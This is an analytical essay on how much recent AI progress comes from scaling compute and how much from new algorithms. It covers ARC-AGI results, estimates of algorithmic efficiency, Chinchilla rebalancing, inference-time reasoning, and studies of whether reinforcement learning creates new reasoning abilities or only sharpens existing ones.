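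Its evidence included a transcript from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test software presented the grids as plain numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours ARC uses for those numbers. The model's training data clearly included ARC puzzles, although Chollet and colleagues could not tell how much this had helped. ARC Prize overstates the contrast with people, whose reasoning also depends on knowledge, though perhaps to a lesser degree. A chess master, for example, reasons much better about chess than about contract law.

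The part about accuracy held up well, since models had nearly saturated ARC-AGI-2 within a year. The part about efficiency is harder to assess. In September 2026 ARC Prize wrote that it had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI in its games. Instead, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using software that preserved its reasoning between moves, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reported that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

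Chollet told a workshop in 2025 that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization", according to the abstract of his talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025). After Astra, he said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his expected date for AGI earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). This shows that the efficiency gap, at least when measured in actions, closed sooner than the foundation expected. He could still be right about the need for new ideas, because OpenAI may have found some.

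### Sutskever, Sutton, LeCun and Marcus

In 2020 Gwern counted Ilya Sutskever among the believers in strong scaling. Sutskever has since left OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Patel that AI had been in an age of scaling from about 2020 to 2025 and was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers. His main complaint was that models generalize much worse than people. He compared them to a student who excels at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice, and expected a second student who did well after 100 hours to go further in later life. This resembles Chollet's comparison of equal skill reached with very different amounts of experience, though Sutskever offered no formula. He still thinks that large amounts of compute are useful.

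Sutton also objects to language models, but he wants machines to discover for themselves even the core knowledge that Chollet wants developers to build in. He told Patel in September 2025 that language models learn to imitate what people write, when they should be learning from the results of their own actions. In his view, they have no goal in the world by which to judge whether an action was right, and they stop learning once training ends. He expects systems that learn continually from experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson because language models rely on human knowledge.

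Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the problem lies in predicting text. He favours networks that learn from video and other sensory data by predicting abstract features of what will happen next, and use those predictions to plan. He left Meta to start a company to pursue this approach, and in January 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that language models were a dead end on the way to superintelligence.

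The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks need to be combined with symbols and explicit models of the world. ARC Prize found that Astra kept notes on the games in its own shorthand, recording objects, rules and planned moves. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the finding "extraordinarily vindicating". He considered the model a genuine advance but said the key question was how robust the ability is. He expected it to have trouble with open-ended, real-world tasks.

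Astra's notes do not settle who was right. Marcus complained that little is known about how the system works. If OpenAI's engineers designed it to build symbolic models, the notes support him. If it learned to do so through ordinary training on a larger scale, they support Gwern's view that larger networks find general procedures on their own. Critics, like supporters of scaling, risk making their position impossible to disprove, in their case by calling every successful method a new idea.

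### The brain's compute budget and evolution's search

The best reply from the scaling side is that nobody knows how much computation people use. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith reviewed several ways of estimating how much computation would match the brain, and most of his figures fell between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second. People took 2.7 minutes on average to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task, so at those rates they would use between 1.6 × 10^15 and 1.6 × 10^19 operations. A language model with 100 billion parameters could write about 8,000 tokens with the lower amount and about 80 million with the higher one. The higher amount would cover the 43 million words that o3 wrote per puzzle, if o3 had about 100 billion parameters. So a person might be thousands of times more efficient than such a system, or no more efficient.

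Critics have a stronger case on energy, because the brain runs on about 20 watts. ARC Prize calculated that the electricity equivalent of one human attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game would cost about 0.067 cents. It paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per attempt, about 19,000 times as much, so the human cost depends heavily on what one counts. Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, but that price covers chips, buildings and profit as well as electricity. An energy gap may also reflect the difference between neurons and silicon more than a difference in how people and models reason.

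The human figures cover only a few minutes at a puzzle and also leave out the hundreds of millions of years of natural selection that shaped the brain. Amodei makes this point when he compares pretraining partly to evolution. But Chollet had already argued in 2019 that evolution encodes information in genes very slowly, that it can encode only features of the world that stay the same for a very long time, and that people therefore cannot have inherited vast amounts of specifically human knowledge. The size of the genome supports his argument, since the genome holds at most about 750 megabytes, while GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each.

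However, Chollet does not count inborn learning strategies as priors, because he considers them part of intelligence itself. Supporters of scaling can argue that if the formula ignores how much searching evolution did to produce a good learner, it should also ignore the compute used in pretraining to the extent that pretraining does the same. Only the puzzle-related knowledge that a model picks up in pretraining would then count against it. Researchers have no agreed method for separating a model's knowledge from its ability to learn, so neither side can yet say how much of pretraining's benefit comes from that knowledge.

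## How much past progress came from compute and how much from better algorithms

Researchers separate the effects of compute and better algorithms on AI progress by estimating compute-equivalent gains, or how many times more compute an old method would need to match a new one. They rarely retrain old designs at modern scale, so they usually have to infer these gains.

### Algorithmic progress as a residual

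Economists have a similar difficulty with productivity. They measure how much a country's output grew, subtract the growth that extra workers and machines can account for, and treat the remainder as productivity growth. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain that studies of AI usually treat algorithmic progress in the same way. The usual model is

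capability = A × T

where T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Capability here means the compute that a fixed reference method would need to do equally well. If capability rises 600-fold while developers use 100 times more compute, A has risen sixfold.

The remainder attributed to algorithms also includes any error in the compute estimate. Companies rarely publish their training compute, and anyone who overestimates it by a factor of three will underestimate the gain from the company's algorithms by the same factor.

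In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Over roughly the same period, developers increased training compute about ten-million-fold. Because the two factors multiply, researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, which attributes about 38% of the combined gain to algorithms and 62% to compute. This split makes sense only if an algorithmic improvement cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale.

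### Removing improvements one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the innovations behind the factor of 22,000 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with ablations, which remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it matters. They swapped one component at a time in a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss.

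| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD as the rule for adjusting the weights | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the function inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Different schedules for the size of the weight adjustments | under 1.05 |

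The gains also overlapped. When the team reversed four of the changes made since 2017 together, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, while multiplying the separate gains predicted a factor of 3.55. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Reversing one change alone therefore exaggerates its contribution.

They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running summary, whereas a transformer can look directly at any earlier token in its context. At this small scale, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient.

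The team then included rough estimates from other research for three improvements it had not tested: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brought the combined factor to about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

### How a gain can grow with compute

To find the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and fitted a scaling law to each design. With compute C, the reducible part of the error fell as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, C^(−0.089) for an early transformer design and C^(−0.093) for a modern one. The two transformer curves were almost parallel, so the improvements since 2017 gave about the same benefit at every scale tested. The LSTM curve was flatter, so LSTMs fell further behind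 transformers as compute grew.

The size of this effect follows from the scaling laws. Suppose the old method's reducible error is aC^(−p) and the new method's is bC^(−q).

1. With compute C, the new method reaches a reducible error of bC^(−q).
2. To match it, the old method needs an amount of compute C₀ for which aC₀^(−p) = bC^(−q).
3. Solving for C₀ gives C₀ = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p).
4. The compute-equivalent gain is C₀/C, which equals (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1).

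If p and q are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If q is larger, the gain grows with compute. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.06, the exponent on C is 0.2, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.6. A method that equals its predecessor at one scale would be about four times as efficient at a thousand times that scale. It would be worse than its predecessor at smaller scales, so researchers who tested it only at those scales would probably drop it.

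Putting the fitted values for the LSTM (a = 39.7, p = 0.067) and the early transformer (b = 74.9, q = 0.089) into the formula gives these gains:

| Training compute (operations) | Gain of the early transformer over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 14 |
| 10^19 | 130 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 1,400 |

The last row uses the team's figure for the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. At that level, the team itself calculates a factor of 1,309, which it splits into a factor of 352 for the switch from LSTMs to transformers and 3.7 for a change called Chinchilla rebalancing.

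The rebalancing corrected a mistake about how to divide training compute between model size and text. In 2020 Kaplan's team advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. With ten times the compute, they would make the model 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that developers should increase both equally, by about 3.2 times each. A common version of their rule is 20 tokens of text per parameter. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. Under the rule, the same compute would have trained a model with about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens.

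Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models in the 2020 study. Following the old advice was only slightly inefficient at that scale, but the efficiency loss grew with compute. Using a formula they derived, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the loss at a factor of 3.7 for 1.3 × 10^22 operations and about 7 for 10^23. They assume that developers switched from the old rule to the new one, but for many models outsiders don't know which rule the developers used.

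### What the reconstruction explains

The improvements that help equally at every scale contribute a factor of about 2.6, mostly from mixture-of-experts designs. The reconstructed total gain is a factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of that gain, the rebalancing for 16% and everything else for 12%.

This leaves a factor of 6.5 between the reconstruction and the 2024 estimate of 22,000. Better data could explain some of it, since Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and left it out of the total. Many small unlisted improvements could also add up. The 2024 estimate may also be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite the economist Parker Whitfill's argument that models with more compute also tend to have better algorithms, which makes their effects hard to separate in historical data. He thinks correcting for this could lower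 the estimate about tenfold, which would eliminate the gap.

The reconstruction is very uncertain because it extrapolates so far. The largest transformer in the experiments took roughly 2 × 10^17 operations to train, about 1/65,000 of the 2023 figure. The team tested making the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger than measured, while keeping the error at 10^16 operations at its observed value. The total then ranged from 485 to 35,860, and the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it in every case.

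Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs. Better tuning might make the LSTM curve steeper and reduce the transformer's advantage. A few changes probably mattered much more than the rest, but the multipliers are rough guesses.

If the pattern holds, companies with different budgets have progressed at very different rates. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 operations, algorithms improved about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would give over ten years. A university group working at that scale would have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

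### Compute and ideas as complements

When a method's value depends on scale, dividing the credit between compute and algorithms becomes arbitrary. Suppose a new method doubles efficiency at a company's current scale, and this gain grows as compute to the power of 0.2, as in the earlier example. The company adopts the method and also increases training compute a thousandfold. The old method would have needed about 8,000 times the original compute to produce an equally good model.

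| Order of the two changes | Factor from the method | Factor from compute | Method's share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, then more compute | 2 | 4,000 | 8% |
| More compute, then new method | 8 | 1,000 | 23% |

Both calculations are correct. They differ because a factor of four appears only when the company has both the method and the compute, and each calculation gives that factor to whichever change came second.

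This supports a third position, that compute and ideas are complements. The transformer made scaling worthwhile, because LSTMs would have wasted much of the extra compute. But its advantage over the LSTM was far smaller in small training runs, so much of its value came from scaling. Because the gains from each depend on the other, progress can't be divided into a share for compute and a share for algorithms.

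Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 without more compute leaves it at 100. Raising T to 1,000 without better algorithms gives 10,000, and raising both gives a million. Real progress is probably less rigid than this, but the formula shows how better ideas could stop helping if compute stayed fixed.

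Complementarity also affects measured rates of progress. Developers increased the training compute of notable models about 4.1-fold a year. If they had discovered nothing after adopting the transformer, its advantage over the LSTM would still have grown every year. Gundlach and colleagues work through such a case, in which developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' algorithmic efficiency rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant factor of two relative to ordinary transformers. Measured "algorithmic progress" may therefore be fast only because compute is growing and the baseline is outdated.

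### Whether growing budgets steered the research

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that algorithmic progress could slow substantially if companies could no longer increase their compute. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the simple model, capability = A × T, doesn't fit the evidence, but offer another possible reason. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more compute each year and so had less reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed amount of compute.

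If compute stopped growing, researchers could shift to getting more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this kind of shift directed technical change. The past link between scale and algorithmic gains would then be due more to what researchers chose to work on than to any law about which algorithms exist.

Some evidence supports this objection. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The target stayed fixed, so larger training runs could not have inflated the figure. However, training GPT-2 took far more compute than the experiments with LSTMs and small transformers, so algorithms could have improved quickly at its scale and slowly at much smaller ones.

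Even if researchers could have found other algorithms, the ones they used from 2012 to 2023 seem to have depended on growing compute for most of their value.

### Why published estimates disagree

Published rates of algorithmic progress differ partly because researchers hold different things fixed. Besides their own GPT-2 example, Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates for the whole training process, including the stages after pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmark scores to estimate the gain.

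| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Loss on text | 2.1 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2019–2026 | GPT-2's loss | 2.5 times |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Loss on text | about 3 times |
| Whole training process, lower estimate | Overall capability | 3.5 times |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmark performance | about 6 times |
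| Whole training process, higher estimate | Overall capability | 10 times |

Over five years, a gain of 2 times a year compounds to 32-fold, while a gain of 6 times a year compounds to nearly 7,800-fold.

Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models had scores on the same benchmarks, so the team gave each model a number for capability and each benchmark a number for difficulty, choosing the numbers that best predicted the known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. This puts old and new models on one scale, so researchers can compare their capability with their training compute. Reducing capability to one number hides differences between models. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one with images.

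Benchmark scores can also reflect improvements that don't appear in pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. If these scores are from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates with the method of Ho and colleagues, the gap would be equivalent to about 30 times more training compute, based on the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use.

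The measured gain from better algorithms also depends on how much compute researchers use for the comparison. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, a 3.3-fold gain. But if the company retrains the 2026 design with only 10^25 operations, the older algorithms might need just 2.5 × 10^25 to match it, a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson guesses that companies compare new algorithms with those from a few months or a year earlier. If so, growing compute would inflate their estimates much less than it inflates a comparison with a decade-old LSTM.

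In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Matthias Mertens and colleagues analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 to explain why some models perform better than others, rather than why models improve over time. They attributed 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to training compute, and found that companies' own techniques and shared algorithmic progress mattered more for smaller models. Compute could account for most of the differences between rivals even if shared ideas drove most of the progress, because a method that every company adopts can improve all their models without making one better than another.

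### Kaplan's disclosure about Claude

Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, writes in his December 2026 essay that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. He adds that public estimates of these models' training compute have typically been too high.

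In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum user backslashN reports a clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that "most" does not rule out the company's largest models having used more.

The disclosure is strong evidence against the idea that each advance needs a larger training run. It also suggests that outsiders who overestimated Anthropic's compute underestimated how much its algorithms contributed. But Anthropic may not be typical. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors.

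A training run of 10^26 operations is about 320 times larger than GPT-3's. Kaplan can be right that better methods produced most of the recent gains even if those methods would have achieved much less at GPT-3's scale. He describes recent years at one company, while Gundlach and colleagues studied public methods up to 2023, so the two accounts don't contradict each other.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's results for 13 models released since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Researchers can't tell from the losses alone how much of this came from larger training runs. To work that out, they would need disclosures of each model's training compute and, ideally, some runs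 of the old methods at the new scale.

### The compute needed to discover algorithms

A small final training run can also follow many experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. That spending includes the cost of serving customers, so it doesn't show how much the company spent on research.

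Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pretraining innovations behind two openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He added up the compute used in the experiments described in the original papers. Nine of the innovations took almost no operations to develop, often because they performed the same calculation more efficiently and researchers could test them without training a whole model. Some of these nine still required many chips at once. For the rest, the compute used in development grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than the 1.3-fold annual improvement in computing power per dollar.

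Many important ideas nevertheless took little compute to develop. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight graphics chips, and training GPT-3 took around 8,000 times as many. Barnett found that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 innovations even if nobody had been allowed to use more compute than it took to train GPT-2.

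Barnett's totals are good evidence that a breakthrough need not require a huge experiment. They are weaker evidence of the total compute needed to find one, because he counted only the experiments reported in each paper. He left out failed ideas, earlier research and many of the later tests that showed a method still worked at larger scale. The totals also exclude methods that companies kept secret.

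Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which compute and research labour jointly determine progress in software:

rate of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling only labour, which includes work done by AI systems, speeds up progress by 46%. Doubling only research compute speeds it up by 37%, and doubling both doubles the rate. Research needs both labour to come up with ideas and compute to test them.

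METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli revised this estimate, arguing that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Once he accounts for that extra compute, AI's share falls below 50%. His result depends on an assumption about how much compute Anthropic added, but it shows that compute can account for much of a speed-up even in finding new ideas.

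## Whether reasoning models are a new idea or another way to spend compute

With reasoning models, it is hard to separate the effect of compute from the effect of new ideas, because developers changed both at about the same time. They trained the models in a new way and let them use far more inference compute on each question.

### Longer chains, parallel attempts and refinement loops

Developers have three main ways to buy accuracy at inference, and they often combine them.

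In a longer chain of thought, the model writes more steps before it answers, so it can drop a failed approach and try another. But an early mistake that it misses can make all the later steps wrong.

With parallel attempts, the model answers the same question many times, and software submits the most common answer. The attempts differ because the model chooses each token partly at random. ARC Prize had to set the number of attempts separately from the reasoning effort when it tested an early version of OpenAI's o3, according to its *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*.

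A refinement loop repeatedly proposes a solution, checks it and improves it. For an ARC-AGI puzzle, the model might write a program that carries out the rule. Software runs the program on the demonstrations and reports which cells are wrong, and the model revises the program. Each revision can use what earlier errors revealed, which parallel attempts can't do because each starts from scratch. Chollet and colleagues describe two such loops from 2025. Berman's loop evolved rules written in ordinary language, while Pang's wrote them in Python and built a library of reusable pieces.

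### Finding a right answer and choosing it

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a puzzle on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For a puzzle that the model solves only 5% of the time, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
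| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Scoring it means checking every attempt against the known answer, but a real solver has to pick one attempt.

Voting across a model's attempts works when the correct answer appears more often than any single wrong answer. In 100 attempts at this puzzle, about five would be right. If 30 others made the same mistake, the vote would select that wrong answer, and running 1,000 attempts would only make that outcome more certain. If no wrong answer appeared more than twice, the five correct attempts would win.

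Refinement loops suit programming and ARC-AGI because one correct attempt is enough when a reliable checker can identify it. However, ARC-AGI's demonstrations are an imperfect checker. In ARC Prize's miniature puzzle, the rule about the left-hand column fits every demonstration but fails on the test.

### Signs of a new idea

In April 2025 ARC Prize tested the newly released public version of o3. The model scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at medium reasoning effort, while typical systems that wrote a single chain of thought clustered around 30%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) calls this double the usual score, although it is about 1.8 times as high. ARC Prize thought larger base models (models that have only been pretrained) or standard chains of thought could not easily explain the jump. It suggested that OpenAI might have found a better way to sample or process the reasoning,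 but called this speculative because OpenAI had not disclosed the design.

The 53% may be slightly low, since o3 returned answers for only 93 of the 100 puzzles and ARC Prize marked the rest wrong. But the same model at the same setting scored only 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles of the same kind, so whatever OpenAI had found did not yet extend to them.

Two xAI models give the claim firmer support because they cost almost the same to run. In ARC Prize's mid-2025 results, Grok 3, a large ordinary language model, scored 5.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.0093 per task. Grok 3 Mini, a smaller reasoning model, scored 16.5% on its low setting at $0.0099. The small difference in price cannot explain a threefold difference in score, although price is only a rough guide to the computation used.

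By the end of that year, ARC Prize ranked the "invention and scale up" of chain-of-thought reasoning alongside that of transformers, crediting both the idea and its scaling.

### Signs of higher spending

A reasoning system can use far more computation without any visible benefit. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 reasoning tokens on a puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96, and the extra tokens could not have improved a correct answer. ARC Prize had already seen a smaller difference with o3, which used more tokens at high effort than at medium effort to reach the same answers.

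Extra computation does increase accuracy across a whole set of puzzles. The table below compares Poetiq's refinement loop for Gemini 3 Pro with Deep Think, using figures from TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). The last column divides the extra cost of running 100 puzzles by the number of extra puzzles solved.

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task | Cost of each extra puzzle solved |
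|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77.16 | $545 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | 54% | $30.57 | $129 |

Poetiq spent heavily for its 23 points, which supports the view that reasoning is a way to spend compute. But its loop beat Deep Think at 40% of the cost, so how a system spends compute matters too. Poetiq reported that the same loop brought Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to a similar score for about $60 per task, which suggests the method did not depend on one company's model.

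### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

If reinforcement learning gives a model new ways to reason, reasoning models are more than a way to use extra compute on existing abilities. Training may instead only make a model more likely to produce reasoning it could already produce, which researchers call sharpening. They look for sharpening by comparing a model's performance before and after training when it is allowed different numbers of attempts.

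An invented example with two problems shows what they look for:

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model looks far better on a normal test, yet it has lost the ability to solve Problem B.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt or a few, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128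 attempts.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The team read the base model's correct answers to 25 very hard problems from another test and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The base models also assigned high probability to the text the trained models wrote. By contrast, a small model trained by distillation, meaning on the written reasoning of a stronger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement learning methods of the time did not produce fundamentally new reasoning, and suggested that better exploration might change this.

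Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that the test is biased against training. Developers typically let a model try each training problem about eight times per round. If it succeeds once, its estimated success rate is one in eight, and at that rate the chance of failing 256 times in a row is practically zero. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied.

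Chen and colleagues found that training beyond the fifth pass through the problems raised one-attempt accuracy on two hard mathematics tests only from 37.3% to 37.7%. Over the same period, pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Ordinary training enabled the model to solve some problems it could not solve before, but it stopped solving a larger number that it previously could. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests.

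"Unsolved" here means that the base model failed 256 times. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average would still fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of these problems.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the task. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics usually did better than its base model on mathematics tests with one attempt, but worse with 1,024 attempts. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, the success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

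Across 240 questions, the trained model used fewer strategies per question than the base model, an average of 2.66 compared with 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search, a faster method that repeatedly halves the search range.

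This is weak evidence that training created a new strategy, since 16 samples have a 44% chance of missing a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically that training can raise the number of solvable problems just by making rare strategies more common.

Other results from 2026 depend on where training starts and how large the model is:

- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports mostly sharpening when a model had already studied worked solutions to the same questions. When reinforcement learning started directly from a pretrained model, success improved with both one attempt and 32. Yue's mathematics experiments also started from pretrained models, however, and 32 attempts may be too few to reveal a later crossover.
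- Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained a model with a trillion parameters and observed a "discovery" phase, in which it could solve more problems, followed by a longer phase of sharpening. They consider this a validation of the bitter lesson, but they needed several changes to the training method to keep such a large run stable.
- *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its own evidence for sharpening decisive. One-attempt accuracy rose by 2.1 points, while the success rate with 64 attempts fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Those fractions match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the whole decline may come from one problem.

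Part of the disagreement is about what counts as "new". Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, so whether an ability was "already there" depends on how many attempts one allows. Sharpening can also be very valuable. If training raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 50%, one attempt is as likely to succeed as about 690 were before, and nobody has to pick the right answer out of hundreds. That is a large improvement in method by the definition used for algorithmic progress, even if the trained model never uses a strategy that the base model lacked.

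### Ceilings on reinforcement learning

More reinforcement learning does not raise scores indefinitely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time to find out how the gains grow. Their results fit an S-shaped curve:

score = R + (A − R) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the score before training, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. If B is 1, a developer gets 50% of the possible gain at M, 90% at nine times M and 99% at 99 times M. Going from 90% to 99% therefore takes ten times as much compute as reaching 90%.

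The team fitted the formula to the first half of a 100,000 chip-hour run, and its forecast closely matched the second half. This predictability supports the scaling camp, but the ceiling applies only to a fixed model, dataset and training method, so developers have to change one of these to go beyond it.

Many popular adjustments only helped models approach their performance ceiling faster. Others raised the ceiling, including a change in numerical precision that seems to have little to do with reasoning. The software that generates a model's answers and the software that trains it calculate slightly different probabilities. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger models also had higher ceilings. These results fit the moderate view that compute drives progress while routine engineering supplies the necessary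 improvements.

### Ord's argument about the price of reasoning

Toby Ord argues that both longer thinking and reinforcement learning need enormous increases in compute. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the model he assumed it was built on. He estimated how much better the reasoning model would do if it wrote no more than its predecessor, and attributed the rest of the gain to longer reasoning.

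| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half the gain to each source. Ord points out that they switched off the new model's thinking when comparing it with the old model, and that it still wrote about twice as much as the old one.

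Ord's split probably understates how much training contributed. As he says, reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of reasoning chains up to 30 times as long. The older model might have gained much less from the same number of tokens, for example by making 30 parallel attempts and taking a vote, but Ord does not make that comparison. Part of the gain required both the training and the longer chains, so it can't be assigned to either one alone. The same is true of transformers and training compute.

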